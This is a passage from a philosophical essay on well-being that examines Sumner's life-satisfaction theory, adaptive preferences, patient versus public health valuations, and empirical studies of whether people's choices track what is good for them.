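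Sumner came to this view through hedonism. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), he argues that the classical utilitarians were right to tie well-being to experience but wrong to look for it in sensations. His leg muscles hurt badly after his first marathon, but he would have felt cheated without the pain, and some lobotomy patients report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it. Sumner borrows a distinction from the physician Eric Cassell between pain, a sensation, and suffering, a person's response to everything that has happened to her. One of Cassell's patients, a 35-year-old sculptor with breast cancer, was in severe pain, but she also suffered because the treatment had changed her face, taken almost all her hair and confined her to bed. Cassell concluded that the only way to find out whether someone is suffering is to ask her. Sumner thinks enjoyment works the same way,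 and that happiness is such a response to the conditions of one's life.

But people can only respond to the life they think they have. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, explains Sumner's information condition with a well-known case. A businessman believes that his family loves him and his town respects him, but his wife is unfaithful, his children are nice to him so that they can borrow the car, his neighbours want his donations and his partner is embezzling from the firm. If he learned all this, he might say that his life had been a farce, or that it had been great anyway. Sumner thinks there is no single correct reaction. A fact matters only if learning it would change the person's own assessment, so nobody else can decide that deception ruined his life.

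Sumner therefore treats a self-assessment as authoritative until someone shows that it fails one of the two conditions. Saying that the person has poor priorities does not show this. Griffin would tell a woman who is unmoved by accomplishment that she lacks understanding. Sumner would ask whether she has missed some fact that she would care about, and whether anyone manipulated her into wanting so little. If neither is true, he would accept that she is doing as well as she thinks. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that these conditions lead Sumner to an extreme form of subjectivism, and they do leave a critic few grounds for challenging a self-assessment.

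### The life one has and the life one wanted

Suppose a man who has never wanted a dog inherits one and finds that he loves having it around. The dog adds nothing to his well-being under a theory that counts only his prior aims. Sumner objected that such theories leave out pleasant surprises. Bykvist (2002) agrees in *Sumner On Desires and Well-Being*, though he thinks achieving one's aims can still be enough to make a life better. For Sumner, the man's satisfaction with his life with the dog is what counts, even though he never wanted one.

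Heathwood's desire theory also handles the case of the dog, because it counts what a person wants while he has it. The two approaches may be more similar than they look. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025), a working paper by the philosopher Michael Plant, argues that life-satisfaction theories are the same as Parfit's proposal to count only desires about one's life as a whole. Plant asks how someone could assess her life overall except by comparing it with how she wants it to go.

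Daniel Haybron had distinguished desire theories from life satisfaction theories on the grounds that people can get what they want without finding out, and will then be no more satisfied. Plant answers that philosophers have formulated both kinds of theory with and without a requirement that the person believe she is getting what she wants. That is true, but Sumner requires both that a person is satisfied and that she would remain satisfied if she learned the facts. His theory therefore still differs from any desire theory that counts successes the person never hears about.

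Sumner's view also differs from one that treats survey answers as evidence of well-being. Surveys typically ask people to rate their overall satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. For Sumner, well-being consists in the satisfaction itself, and the number is only a report of it. On his view, an answer of 8 can overstate a person's well-being, either because she is less satisfied than she says or because her satisfaction depends on deception or manipulation. A hedonist who uses the same survey takes the 8 as a rough sign of how she feels from day to day, and has no special reason to discount it if her husband is secretly unfaithful.

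### Trouble with the information condition

Petersen imagines that a stranger points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. You have never felt worse in your life. But the gun was a toy, and if you had known that, you would have run off. If an experience that rests on a false belief cannot affect your well-being, those ten seconds were not bad for you, at least until you learn the truth and decide what to make of them. This is hard to accept. Sumner could avoid this conclusion. He holds that enjoyment and suffering are enough for well-being in animals and small children, and he could say the same about an adult's terror. But then some things would affect an adult's well-being without meeting his conditions, so well-being would not consist only of authentic happiness.

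Another of Petersen's cases matters more to utilitarians. You have time to visit only one of two dying acquaintances, Adam and Beth. Adam would be overjoyed because he would think you had come out of affection. In fact you don't like him and would be there to ease your conscience. If he knew this, he would say the visit had done him no good. Beth knows why you would visit and would enjoy it a little anyway. If well-being is all that matters morally, and Adam's happiness is not well-being, only Beth's small gain counts.

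Sumner could say that Adam's happiness contributes to his well-being, though less than it would if he were not deceived. Petersen points out that Sumner could then no longer treat information as necessary for well-being. That concession seems reasonable, because Adam plainly gets something out of the visit.

People also revise their view of the past when they have learned nothing new about it. Plant describes someone who was very satisfied with a hard-partying youth but decides, in a more puritanical old age, that those years went badly. He thinks theories like Sumner's are appealing partly because they allow her to do this. Petersen sees a difficulty, because she might change her mind again, and Sumner does not say which of her verdicts has authority. Suppose she has all the facts throughout, and rates her student years 8 at the time, 3 when she is sixty and 7 when she is eighty. If her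 latest rating is always the one that counts, then how well her life went at twenty depends on what she will think at eighty, and a utilitarian cannot settle its value while she might still change her mind. It would be simpler to start from the 8 and correct it only for what she later learns, not for changes in her values.

### Being content with little

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story to introduce what philosophers now call adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting something because they can't have it. Elster treats this process as unconscious, unlike a deliberate decision to want less. In *Sour Grapes*, he makes two complaints against utilitarians who aim to satisfy people's desires. If preferences adapted completely to whatever people had, every policy would satisfy them, so the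 theory could not recommend one policy over another. And satisfying an adapted preference does not seem good enough, since the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

Sumner's information condition rules out the self-assessment of the fox in the fable, who wrongly believes the grapes are sour, but not that of a fox who is right about the grapes and has simply stopped wanting them.

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, was worried about people who resemble this second fox. His examples include a hopeless beggar, a landless labourer and a dominated housewife, who may have come to terms with their lives and report more satisfaction than we would expect. They need not be misinformed, since they know how they live. Sen thought that measuring well-being by satisfaction would hide their deprivation, and that we should look instead at what people are able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum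 has used similar cases, many of them about poor women in India, to argue that governments should secure a list of such abilities for everyone, including people who have not learned to want them.

Sumner agrees that we should not take these people's reports at face value, but denies that they have the wrong values. He says, as quoted by Petersen, that they "have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". Indoctrination or exploitation has lowered the standards by which they judge their lives, so their assessments fail the autonomy condition.

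This keeps Sen's values out of the theory, but Sumner then cannot say how badly the beggar is doing, because he has set aside the beggar's own verdict and cannot replace it with anyone else's. He could ask what the beggar would say after growing up free to form his own values, but that person might be as different from the actual beggar as the ideal adviser was from the person she advised. The condition also requires distinguishing indoctrination from ordinary upbringing, which gives everyone standards they did not choose. Petersen notes that Sumner does not specify the best account of autonomy, and the condition is hard to apply without one.

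The philosopher Serene Khader warns against treating deprivation as a sign that people can't think for themselves. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she quotes researchers who say that girls in sub-Saharan Africa leave school because they can't make decisions about their own lives, and that girls in Vietnam leave partly because they can't imagine voicing their opinions. She calls such claims a staple of storytelling about women in the global South. But a girl who leaves school because her family can't pay the fees may have judged her prospects accurately.

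Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes three mistakes that outsiders make, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They assume that a person who makes the best of a bad situation would choose the same thing if she had better options. They overlook trade-offs, as when a woman risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could leave her without his income and in physical danger. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

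The mistake about bad options is easy to make because many of the standard examples in this debate concern what people put up with, not what they say about their lives. *Adaptive Preferences*, a study of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, contrasts theories on which she must be irrational or lack autonomy with theories on which accepting abuse can be a sound response to her alternatives. Either way, a woman who stays with a violent husband has not said that her life is going well, and if asked she might rate it 2 out of 10. Her staying is a problem for people who infer well-being from choices, but Sumner's view would be in difficulty only if she rated her life highly.

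Khader does not think that everything deprived people want is good for them. She calls a preference adaptive when it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, when the person formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and when we believe that scrutiny and better conditions might persuade her to change it. She wants development workers to decide together with the people concerned what flourishing would mean for them. The reviewer objects that Khader infers that these people are autonomous from the fact that treating them otherwise would be wrong or ineffective. The objection is fair, but the mistakes Khader lists still show that poverty alone is weak evidence of defective agency. Her standard does not support Sumner, though, because it measures a life by how far the person flourishes, not by how satisfied she is.

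Some adaptation is reasonable. A violinist who loses a finger may come to love conducting, partly because she can no longer play. The fox likewise decides the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, but the violinist knows why her preference changed and is glad that it did. One suggestion is that an adaptation is reasonable, rather than sour grapes, if the person approves of it. By this test most people have adapted reasonably to their height, their talents and the century they live in. But a beggar whose parents taught him that he deserved nothing might also approve of his modest wants, since the same lesson could have shaped his approval.

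### When patients and the public disagree

Many health agencies face a milder version of this problem when they compare treatments by quality-adjusted life-years. They multiply the years a patient lives by a value for her state of health, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. These values can depend on who supplies them, because people with a disability or chronic illness often rate their own state higher than outsiders who imagine it. In their review of the arguments about whom to ask, Ernstsson and Åström distinguish valuations based on experience of a health state from those based on a description.

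Whether we use the public's valuations or patients' can decide which treatment gets funded. Suppose the public values life with some condition at 0.6, while patients value it at 0.8. One treatment would cure a patient who has ten years to live, and another would give a patient five extra years with the condition. These invented figures give the following gains in quality-adjusted life-years.

| Treatment | Using the public's value | Using patients' value |
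|---|---|---|
| Cure for ten years | 4 | 2 |
| Five more years with the condition | 3 | 4 |

An agency choosing between the cure and the extra years would choose the cure if it used the public's value, but the extra years if it used patients' value. A higher rating of life with the condition makes it more worthwhile to keep patients alive, but less worthwhile to cure them or to prevent the condition in others. Patients therefore do not simply gain when an agency adopts their valuations.

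*Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared*, a meta-analysis of 40 estimates from 30 studies, found that patients' and the public's valuations differed by 0.20 standard deviations. If patients give the higher values, and both groups' values follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average patient gives a higher value than about 58 per cent of the public. This difference is small, and an earlier meta-analysis had found no systematic difference. But the difference varies a good deal around the average. It depends on the health problem, according to *Differences Between Patients' And General Population's Measures Of Quality Of Life Vary* (2014), from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics.

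Comparing patients with the public also doesn't always mean comparing experience with imagination, because members of the public can rate the state of health they are in. Teni (2023) compared patients' ratings of their own health from nine Swedish national registers, which covered 172,070 people, with data from 41,761 people in the general population. The Swedish values used in the study were experience-based. Teni also had patients' ratings from a year later. Such a study is better suited to detecting adaptation than a single survey because it can compare the same people at two times.

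Adaptation by itself does not explain why outsiders give lower values. Suppose a woman rates her life at 80 out of 100 before she loses the use of her legs and at 40 just afterwards. Within two years she has learned to get around and found new work, and her rating has climbed to 70. A healthy man who pictures her first few weeks will say 40, which is 30 points too low. If she had never adapted, she would say 40 as well, and they would agree. They would also agree if he had foreseen her whole recovery, because he would then say 70. In this simple case,

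gap = adaptation that takes place − adaptation that outsiders foresee.

If he foresees 10 of the 30 points, the gap is 20. Real gaps may have other causes. A patient may compare herself with other patients, so her 70 no longer means the same as a healthy person's. Some researchers think that patients can imagine pain and anxiety more accurately than healthy people can, which could raise or lower the values they give.

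Perhaps 20 of the 30 points the woman recovered come from new skills, new work and new interests, and the other 10 from no longer minding that she can't get into most of the shops in her town. Outsiders who fail to foresee the 20 are wrong about her life. Sen would have a point about the 10, although the woman may also be right that shops matter less than she used to think. Neither the size of the gap nor her overall rating shows how much of her recovery comes from each source.

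Defenders of public valuations argue that health policy affects everyone, as taxpayers and possible future patients, and that adaptation to illness should not count. In favour of patients, ISPOR says that their values better reflect the actual experience of a health state, while the public's reflect a social perspective on how to share out resources. Paying for the health service may give the public a right to decide how to spend the money, but it doesn't make them better judges of what illness is like. *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?* reports that decision-makers in Germany do not accept values from the general population. The researchers therefore surveyed people with rheumatism and diabetes in Germany and Spain, and looked for a way to combine patients' preferences with the public's. A combined figure may be a sensible compromise for a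 budget, though it is hard to say what it measures.

### Can a verdict on one's own life be arbitrary?

On Sumner's theory, most patients' ratings should count in full, because most patients are neither deceived nor indoctrinated. Haybron doubts that such ratings express a settled judgement. In a passage that Plant quotes, he says that life is "full of apples and oranges" and that few people have a clear idea of how to add them up, so any overall verdict will be largely arbitrary, even from the person's own point of view. Plant replies that if people have authority over how their lives are going, they may judge those lives however they like.

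Plant's reply works if the complaint is only that people lack an approved method. But suppose Cassell's sculptor would rate her life 3 when she thinks about her work and 7 when she thinks about her friends, and has no view about how much weight to give each. Then she has no single verdict that her well-being could consist in, and telling her that she has authority does not give her one.

Haybron also observes that people can be satisfied with a life that they think is going badly, because they think it is good enough in the circumstances. Plant answers that the theory can refer to the person's judgement of how well her life is going instead of her satisfaction. This answers the objection to the theory, but surveys still ask about satisfaction, and a beggar who answers 7 may mean only that things could be worse. He may still have his own values and remember what a better life would be like,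 and the mistake would be ours for reading his answer as a judgement that his life is going well.

Plant thinks theories of this kind face more serious problems. If a person's life goes as well as she judges it to, she can make it go perfectly by deciding that it does. Her reason might be that she has a philosophy degree, or that Paris is the capital of France. Sumner's conditions do not rule out her judgement, because she has her facts right and nobody has manipulated her.

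Sumner can reply that people don't decide to be satisfied. On his account, a happy person experiences her life as fulfilling, and she can't make that happen just by giving it a 10. But people can teach themselves over many years to be content with what they have. Plant suggests that a government that accepted such a theory should encourage this, since it could be quicker than making people richer. Someone who became calm and cheerful by studying the Stoics would surely be better off in one respect, because she would feel better, but it is harder to believe that her life would lack nothing if she were also poor and friendless.

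Plant's other objection is that a dog can feel pain but can't assess its life as a whole. If well-being consists in such assessments, then setting the dog on fire would not make its life go worse. Sumner's own theory avoids this implication, because it requires only enjoyment and suffering in creatures that are incapable of anything more. Plant replies that at some point in our ancestry, an ape that could assess its life had parents that could not quite do so, and it would be strange if well-being were one thing for the parents and another for their child. This reply is not decisive, since many real differences have blurred boundaries. But Plant also asks why feeling good should be good in itself for a dog and not for a person, and it is hard to see how Sumner could answer.

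### Tiberius on values

Valerie Tiberius agrees that well-being depends on a person's own point of view, but she looks for it in the person's values, not in their overall verdict on their life. On her value fulfilment theory, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses at length, a life goes well to the extent that the person fulfils their values over the long term. A person values something when they have certain desires and feelings about it and judge that it gives them reasons to pursue it and to consider it when planning their life. A person can therefore be wrong about how well they are doing. For example, a man who values his friends and his health may rate his life 9 in a year when he has neglected both to get a promotion.

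A person can also have the wrong values, but only by tests that start from his own. For Tiberius, a value is appropriate if it suits the person's desires and emotions, if he endorses it on reflection, and if he can fulfil it together with his other values over time. If a slave values obedience but also feels anger that conflicts with it, her anger counts against that value. If nothing in her conflicts with it, Tiberius concedes that the slave's life could be going well for her, and says the same of the man who counts blades of grass.

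Many people will find this too generous to slavery. Still, Tiberius helps more with adaptation than Sumner does, because she looks at what else the person wants and feels, which is easier to find out than whether they formed their values freely. This fits Khader's observation that deprived people usually fail to want what is good for them in only some parts of their lives, and often resist in others.

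The reviewer raises a harder case, which Tiberius mentions only briefly. Some people are so depressed that they value nothing. Their lives are obviously going badly, but they have no values for their lives to fall short of. Tiberius agrees that their lives go badly, but the reviewer doubts that her theory supports this. He suggests that a depressed person's emotional nature, which probably includes a need to care about something, remains unfulfilled. That seems right, but it means that how a person feels can affect her well-being whatever she values, as hedonists have always said.

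### Self-assessment as evidence

Someone who rejects Sumner's theory can still ask people how their lives are going. Plant is sympathetic to hedonism but thinks life-satisfaction surveys are worth having. A life-satisfaction question lets people apply their own standards and takes about thirty seconds to answer, while asking people to reconstruct the previous day and score how they felt in each part takes around forty minutes. Plant also quotes Haybron's remark that theories of well-being tend to agree, in broad terms, about which lives are better, so an indicator that is reliable on one theory may also be useful on another.

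How good a person's own assessment is as evidence depends on what we want to learn from it. Her report of how much she is suffering now is usually better than anything an observer can offer, as Cassell saw. She is also well placed to say whether her life fits her own priorities, unless someone is deceiving her about it. A change in one person's rating probably reveals more than a difference between two people's ratings, because she is likely to use the scale much as she did last year, though a serious illness can change how she uses it.

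Ratings are much weaker evidence about things a person has never had, or about what would happen if her circumstances changed. The woman who lost the use of her legs may be right to rate her life at 70. Her rating is a reason to think each further year of her life is worth a lot to her, and that people who pity her are mistaken. It does not show that she would gain nothing if the shops in her town put in ramps. To find out whether ramps would help her, someone would have to ask her about them, or install them and ask her a year later how her life was going.

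## How reliably do people choose what is good for them?

An economist could also find out whether the ramps would help her by asking what she would give up to have them. If she would pay up to $300 a year, a cost-benefit analysis counts $300 as her benefit, adds the amounts for everyone else in the town, and compares the total with the cost of the ramps. The method treats what people will pay as a measure of what they prefer, and what they prefer as a measure of how well off they are.

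Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, deny that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. People's preferences are not always self-interested, and false beliefs can lead even a self-interested person to prefer what is worse for her. But Hausman and McPherson think welfare economics needs preferences only as evidence of well-being, so it can do without a theory of what well-being is. When people are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what will serve them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. In the earlier notation, u(x) is then evidence of v(x), as Pigou thought, but economists don't have to say what v is.

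These conditions can fail in different ways, and in each case $300 accurately measures the woman's preference but is a poor measure of what she would gain. She may offer $300 mainly because a friend of hers also uses a wheelchair, in which case the sum mostly reflects her friend's good. She may want the ramps for herself but not know that the one shop she cares about will soon close. Or she may have all the facts but be unable to imagine whether she would enjoy going into a shop, because she hasn't been inside one for ten years.

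### Can anyone check the evidence without a theory of well-being?

Hausman says that preferences can be evidence of well-being "regardless of what theory of welfare one accepts". This would suit officials who have to make policy while philosophers disagree about what well-being is. But Hersch (2015) points out in *Can an Evidential Account Justify Relying on Preferences for Well-Being Policy?* that officials who take no side still need something to link well-being to preferences. Sarch (2015) argues in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that the appeal to evidence does not yet fully solve the problem.

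It is hard to tell who is a good judge of their own interests, because the answer depends on what well-being is. Imagine a lawyer who leaves a well-paid job to write novels. She is poor and anxious for ten years, and finishes three good books. A hedonist will probably say that she judged her interests badly. Griffin, who counted accomplishment as a good for everyone, could say that she judged them well. An economist has to choose between these accounts before deciding whether to treat her choices as evidence of what is good for her.

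Hausman answers that economists need some notion of what is good for people but don't have to wait for a satisfactory philosophical theory. They know that health, happiness and enjoyment generally make lives better, and that is enough to recognise many good and bad judges. The man with the cherry allergy is a bad judge of dessert on any theory. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that such generalities don't help where theories disagree, as they do about the lawyer. He also notes Hausman's admission that people often fail to meet all the conditions together. Hausman's answer seems good enough for the allergy and for much ordinary spending. It is weakest for large decisions in which people trade happiness for something else, where a utilitarian would most like to know whether people choose well.

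In his own article in *Philosophy of Science*, Fumagalli defends the view that satisfying informed preferences constitutes well-being, but he requires less of those preferences than Harsanyi did. Harsanyi's true preferences belong to what Fumagalli calls ideal theories, in which people are imagined to have complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Fumagalli rejects those theories as untenable. People can actually form the informed preferences he describes, using accurate information about their options and considered judgement, and these preferences may be partly inconsistent.

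Sugden and other critics say that economists who look for such preferences are looking for a rational agent inside the ordinary person, and that there is no reason to think one exists. Fumagalli answers with a method from Bernheim and the economist Antonio Rangel that doesn't assume such an agent. One option counts as better for a person than another if she never chooses the other when both are available. If her choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, the method does not rank them unless one of her choices rests on a demonstrable mistake. Suppose she would pay up to $12 for a mug after hearing a high price for something else, and up to $7 after hearing a low one. By this method, buying the mug for $5 is good for her and buying it for $15 is not, but there is no answer for prices between $7 and $12.

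This answers the complaint that nobody can reconstruct informed preferences, at least where people are not wildly inconsistent. It gives less support to the claim that well-being consists in satisfying them. Fumagalli defends that claim by saying that people who act on well-informed and consistent preferences tend to get higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". If we can recognise these payoffs without consulting anyone's preferences, informed preferences look like a good guide to well-being, as Hausman and McPherson believe. If the payoffs are whatever the informed person wants, we would expect her to get more of them by acting on informed preferences. In practice both sides would consult the same preferences, and they would disagree only when those preferences conflict with some other sign of how a person is doing.

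### The longer pain

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put their hands in cold water, one at a time. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Each student expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat. The experimenters varied which trial came first and which hand was used for each.

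The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and some more, yet 22 of the 32 chose to repeat it. Of the 21 students whose discomfort had clearly fallen as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 felt little or no relief and split almost evenly. The students had reported their discomfort throughout by turning a dial, which might have drawn their attention to the ending. But in a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 participants also chose the long trial.

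Kahneman and colleagues explain this by how people remember pain. People judge a past episode roughly by the average of its worst and last moments, and its length hardly matters. Suppose, in round figures, that discomfort is 8 throughout the short trial, and that the long trial adds half a minute in which it falls steadily from 8 to 6. Adding up the discomfort in each second gives 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one. Averaging the worst and last moments gives 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so the long trial seems better.

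A hedonist will say that most of the students chose wrongly. This is awkward for Mill, because they had just experienced both alternatives and so were competent judges by his standard, but their preference was evidently a poor guide to which was less painful. The result also counts against the simplest desire theory, on which the trial a student prefers is better for him. It doesn't count against Heathwood's version, since a student presumably wants the pain to stop for as long as it lasts, and an extra half-minute of pain frustrates that desire for longer.

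Informed-preference theorists can also reply that the students' choice rested on false beliefs about what they had gone through, which is the kind of mistake that Bernheim's method allows economists to discount. Most of the students said afterwards, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst. The mistake was odd, because on average they knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge, and one student muttered that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

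Perhaps the students had a reason to accept another half a minute of mild pain, if a less unpleasant memory was worth it. Kahneman and colleagues found no sign of this reasoning in the students' comments, and doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. But memories matter when they last or affect what people do next. A patient who remembers a medical examination as bearable may be more willing to have the next one. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, asks whether doctors should therefore add a period of diminishing pain to a painful procedure, and argues that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma.

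### Expecting to be happier with one thing and choosing another

The students with their hands in cold water presumably wanted less pain and failed to get it. People can also knowingly choose the option they think will make them less happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, described pairs of options to 2,699 people and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier, or more satisfied with life. The participants were 1,066 people in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults interviewed by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six.

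On average the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time. The disagreements were systematic. In Denver, 12 per cent of respondents expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1 per cent said the reverse. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, such as a shorter commute or living near friends, people favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. Here are the students' answers to some of the questions, excluding those who expected to be equally happy either way.

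| First option or second option | Same answer to both questions | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Family visit or money | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Sleep or income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Social life or education | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Interest or career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

Benjamin and colleagues used the choice between an apple and an orange to check their method, because they could think of no reason except enjoyment to prefer one to the other. The last two rows come from scenarios based on what students had listed as their most important recent decisions. Scenarios of that kind showed the least agreement overall.

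None of these gaps can come from a wrong forecast. The student who would choose the practical career said she expects to be happier following her interests. Some psychologists think people in her position make a different mistake, giving too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things they can count, such as salaries. But her choice is a mistake only if happiness was her goal. Benjamin and colleagues found that other expected effects also helped to explain people's choices, above all a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor.

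This study is evidence against the idea that people always aim at their own happiness, and against treating answers to happiness surveys as a record of what people prefer, as some economists do. It doesn't count against hedonism as a theory of well-being, because a hedonist can say that the student will be worse off if she takes the practical career, whatever her aim. But the hedonist can't then use her choice as a sign of what is good for her. An objective-list theorist may think that purpose and control are worth some unhappiness, and a desire theorist will usually side with the choice. The student's concern for her family is harder to classify, because if she takes the job to support her parents, she may be knowingly giving up some of her own good for theirs. Her choice would then fail Hausman and McPherson's condition of self-interest even though she had made no mistake.

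The choices were hypothetical, and people may be nobler or greedier in a survey than when an employer makes them an offer. Some respondents may also have given the same answer twice to seem consistent, which would hide real disagreements. *What Do People Want?*, a later survey by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, goes further in treating happiness as one aim among many. It uses more than a million stated choices over 126 aspects of well-being, collected from 3,358 people, to estimate how much people care about each aspect relative to the others. These weights are very useful to a desire theorist, but a hedonist will regard every aspect except happiness as a means at best.

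### Letting a coin decide

It is hard to find out whether people make good decisions about their jobs and marriages, because those who leave differ from those who stay. Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, avoided this problem by setting up a website where undecided people could toss a virtual coin. They picked a question, such as whether to quit their job or break up with their partner, and the site told them to make the change if the coin came up heads and not to if it came up tails. He analysed 22,511 tosses and surveyed the participants again after two and six months.

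A surprising number of people followed the coin toss. After two months, those who got heads were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than those who got tails. The effect was about a third as large for decisions that Levitt classed as important.

Those who made an important change were about one point happier, on a ten-point scale, than those who did not. This alone shows little, since they may have been in worse jobs to begin with, or more energetic. The coin, however, was random, so the people who got heads and the people who got tails started out alike on average. Levitt therefore estimates the effect of changing as

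effect = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails).

Suppose that 12 more people in every hundred changed after heads than after tails, and that those who got heads ended up 0.12 points happier on average. If the coin affected happiness only through the change, those 12 people gained an average of one point each. For important decisions, Levitt found that change had no statistically significant effect after two months but a large one after six, about one standard deviation in reported happiness. Leaving a job and ending a relationship both had large positive effects by then. For minor decisions, such as dyeing one's hair, change made no clear difference. In the published version, Levitt (2021) reports that people who got heads on an important decision were also more satisfied with what they decided.

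In Levitt's study of people who tossed a coin over a life-changing choice, those who made the change later reported doing much better than those who didn't. Someone who leaves a decision to a coin is presumably close to indifferent, so if her preferences measured her well-being, she should do about equally well either way. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about such choices. This is evidence against judging well-being by what people want at the moment of decision. It is not much of a problem for a theory like Heathwood's or Lin's, which judges each life by the person's attitudes in that life. Someone who leaves her job and is glad of it six months later gets what she wants in the life where she leaves.

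The participants were mostly fans of Levitt's popular writing, young, male and well educated, and they had come to the site because they were stuck on a decision. The result is therefore not evidence about people who are happily married. Those who had followed the coin were also somewhat more likely to answer the surveys, so the figures probably exaggerate its influence on behaviour. Levitt thinks this matters less for the effect on happiness. A person who leaves her partner because of a coin may also feel less guilty than if she had made the decision herself. Bernheim and colleagues' example of Norma, who was better off when somebody else divided the money, suggests that who decides could affect how she feels. If it does, the coin made her happier both by leading her to leave and by reducing her guilt, and the formula counts both as effects of leaving.

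### Paying for what one would rather do without

Social media companies can point to the time people spend on their products as a sign that people benefit. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) tested this by having people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone, than those who kept their accounts. They also knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their subjective well-being rose, and they kept using Facebook less after the experiment ended.

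The usual measure of what Facebook is worth to a user is the payment she would demand to give it up. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* reports that this payment fell by 14 per cent after users had deactivated Facebook for four weeks. Allcott and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the usual measure overstates Facebook's benefit to users.

The two signs conflict, since users want money to give up something that seems to make them less happy. This counts against treating the price as a measure of happiness. Users still asked for most of the original sum after a month without Facebook, so knowing what life without it was like did not bring their preferences into line with their happiness reports. An informed-preference theorist could conclude that Facebook benefits them a little less than they first thought. They may be prepared to be slightly less happy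 in order to keep up with the news or with people they rarely see, or they may want Facebook only out of habit. The price does not show which. The month was also just before an election, which may be an unusually good time to be away from Facebook.

People may also want to be on a platform only because everyone else is. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied American college students who used TikTok and Instagram, in experiments where the students' answers had real consequences. Both platforms made users better off by the standard measure, which is how much a student would need to be paid to leave a platform while others stay. When the researchers also counted the harm to people who are not on the platforms, the total was negative. The 2023 working paper reports that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.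 Bursztyn and colleagues call such a product a trap. Their policy brief for the Brookings Institution, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), describes its users as feeling pressure to join because others have.

An example shows how a sensible person can end up in one. Suppose a student's well-being depends on Instagram as follows, with invented figures.

| Situation | Her well-being |
|---|---|
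| Instagram exists and she uses it | −2 |
| Instagram exists and she stays off it | −10 |
| Instagram does not exist | 0 |

An Instagram user might give up as much as 8 to keep her account, but also give up 2 for Instagram not to exist at all. An economist who looks only at the first figure will record a gain of 8. The user is not making a mistake by keeping her account, because being off Instagram alone would be worse for her, and she doesn't have the option of a world without it.

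The students' results are therefore no evidence against preference theories of well-being, since the students' own preferences revealed the loss once they were asked about the right alternatives. The results do count against inferring well-being from use, even when the user is self-interested, informed and a good judge, so applying Hausman and McPherson's conditions requires checking which alternatives the preference compares. If such a user prefers to use Instagram, given that it exists, that is reliable evidence that using it is better for her than being left out, but no evidence that Instagram has made her life better. The same can happen with long working hours or expensive weddings, where each person's choice makes it harder for others to choose differently.

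### Do other people judge any better?

In all these studies, the evidence that people choose badly came from the people themselves. The cold-water students' choices conflicted with what they had recorded on their dials, Facebook users' reports of how they felt conflicted with the price they had set, and Levitt judged his participants' decisions by what they told him six months later. This evidence is a good reason to trust some self-assessments over others, but it does not show that anyone else would have chosen better.

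Onlookers may make the same mistake. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study of patients undergoing colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The patients rated their discomfort every minute, but their later judgements followed the worst and last moments and ignored the length. The attending doctor and nurse, who didn't see the ratings, also ignored the length when they judged how much each patient had suffered. In another study, people read a series of discomfort ratings that supposedly came from someone listening to a loud drill. They thought that a series of 2, 5, 8 and 4 was much less unpleasant than one of 2, 5 and 8, although the only difference was five more minutes of noise. A patient's own minute-by-minute ratings are therefore a better check on their memory than the doctor's impression, which also ignores length.

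Onlookers may also have views about how other people ought to live. In an experiment by Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels (*What Motivates Paternalism?*, 2021), some participants decided which payments, at various dates, other participants could choose from. Many removed the options that paid less but sooner, believing that this helped, though they could have given advice instead. They acted as if they wanted others to live up to their own ideals of patience, and were not mainly protecting them from temptations that they wished they could resist themselves.

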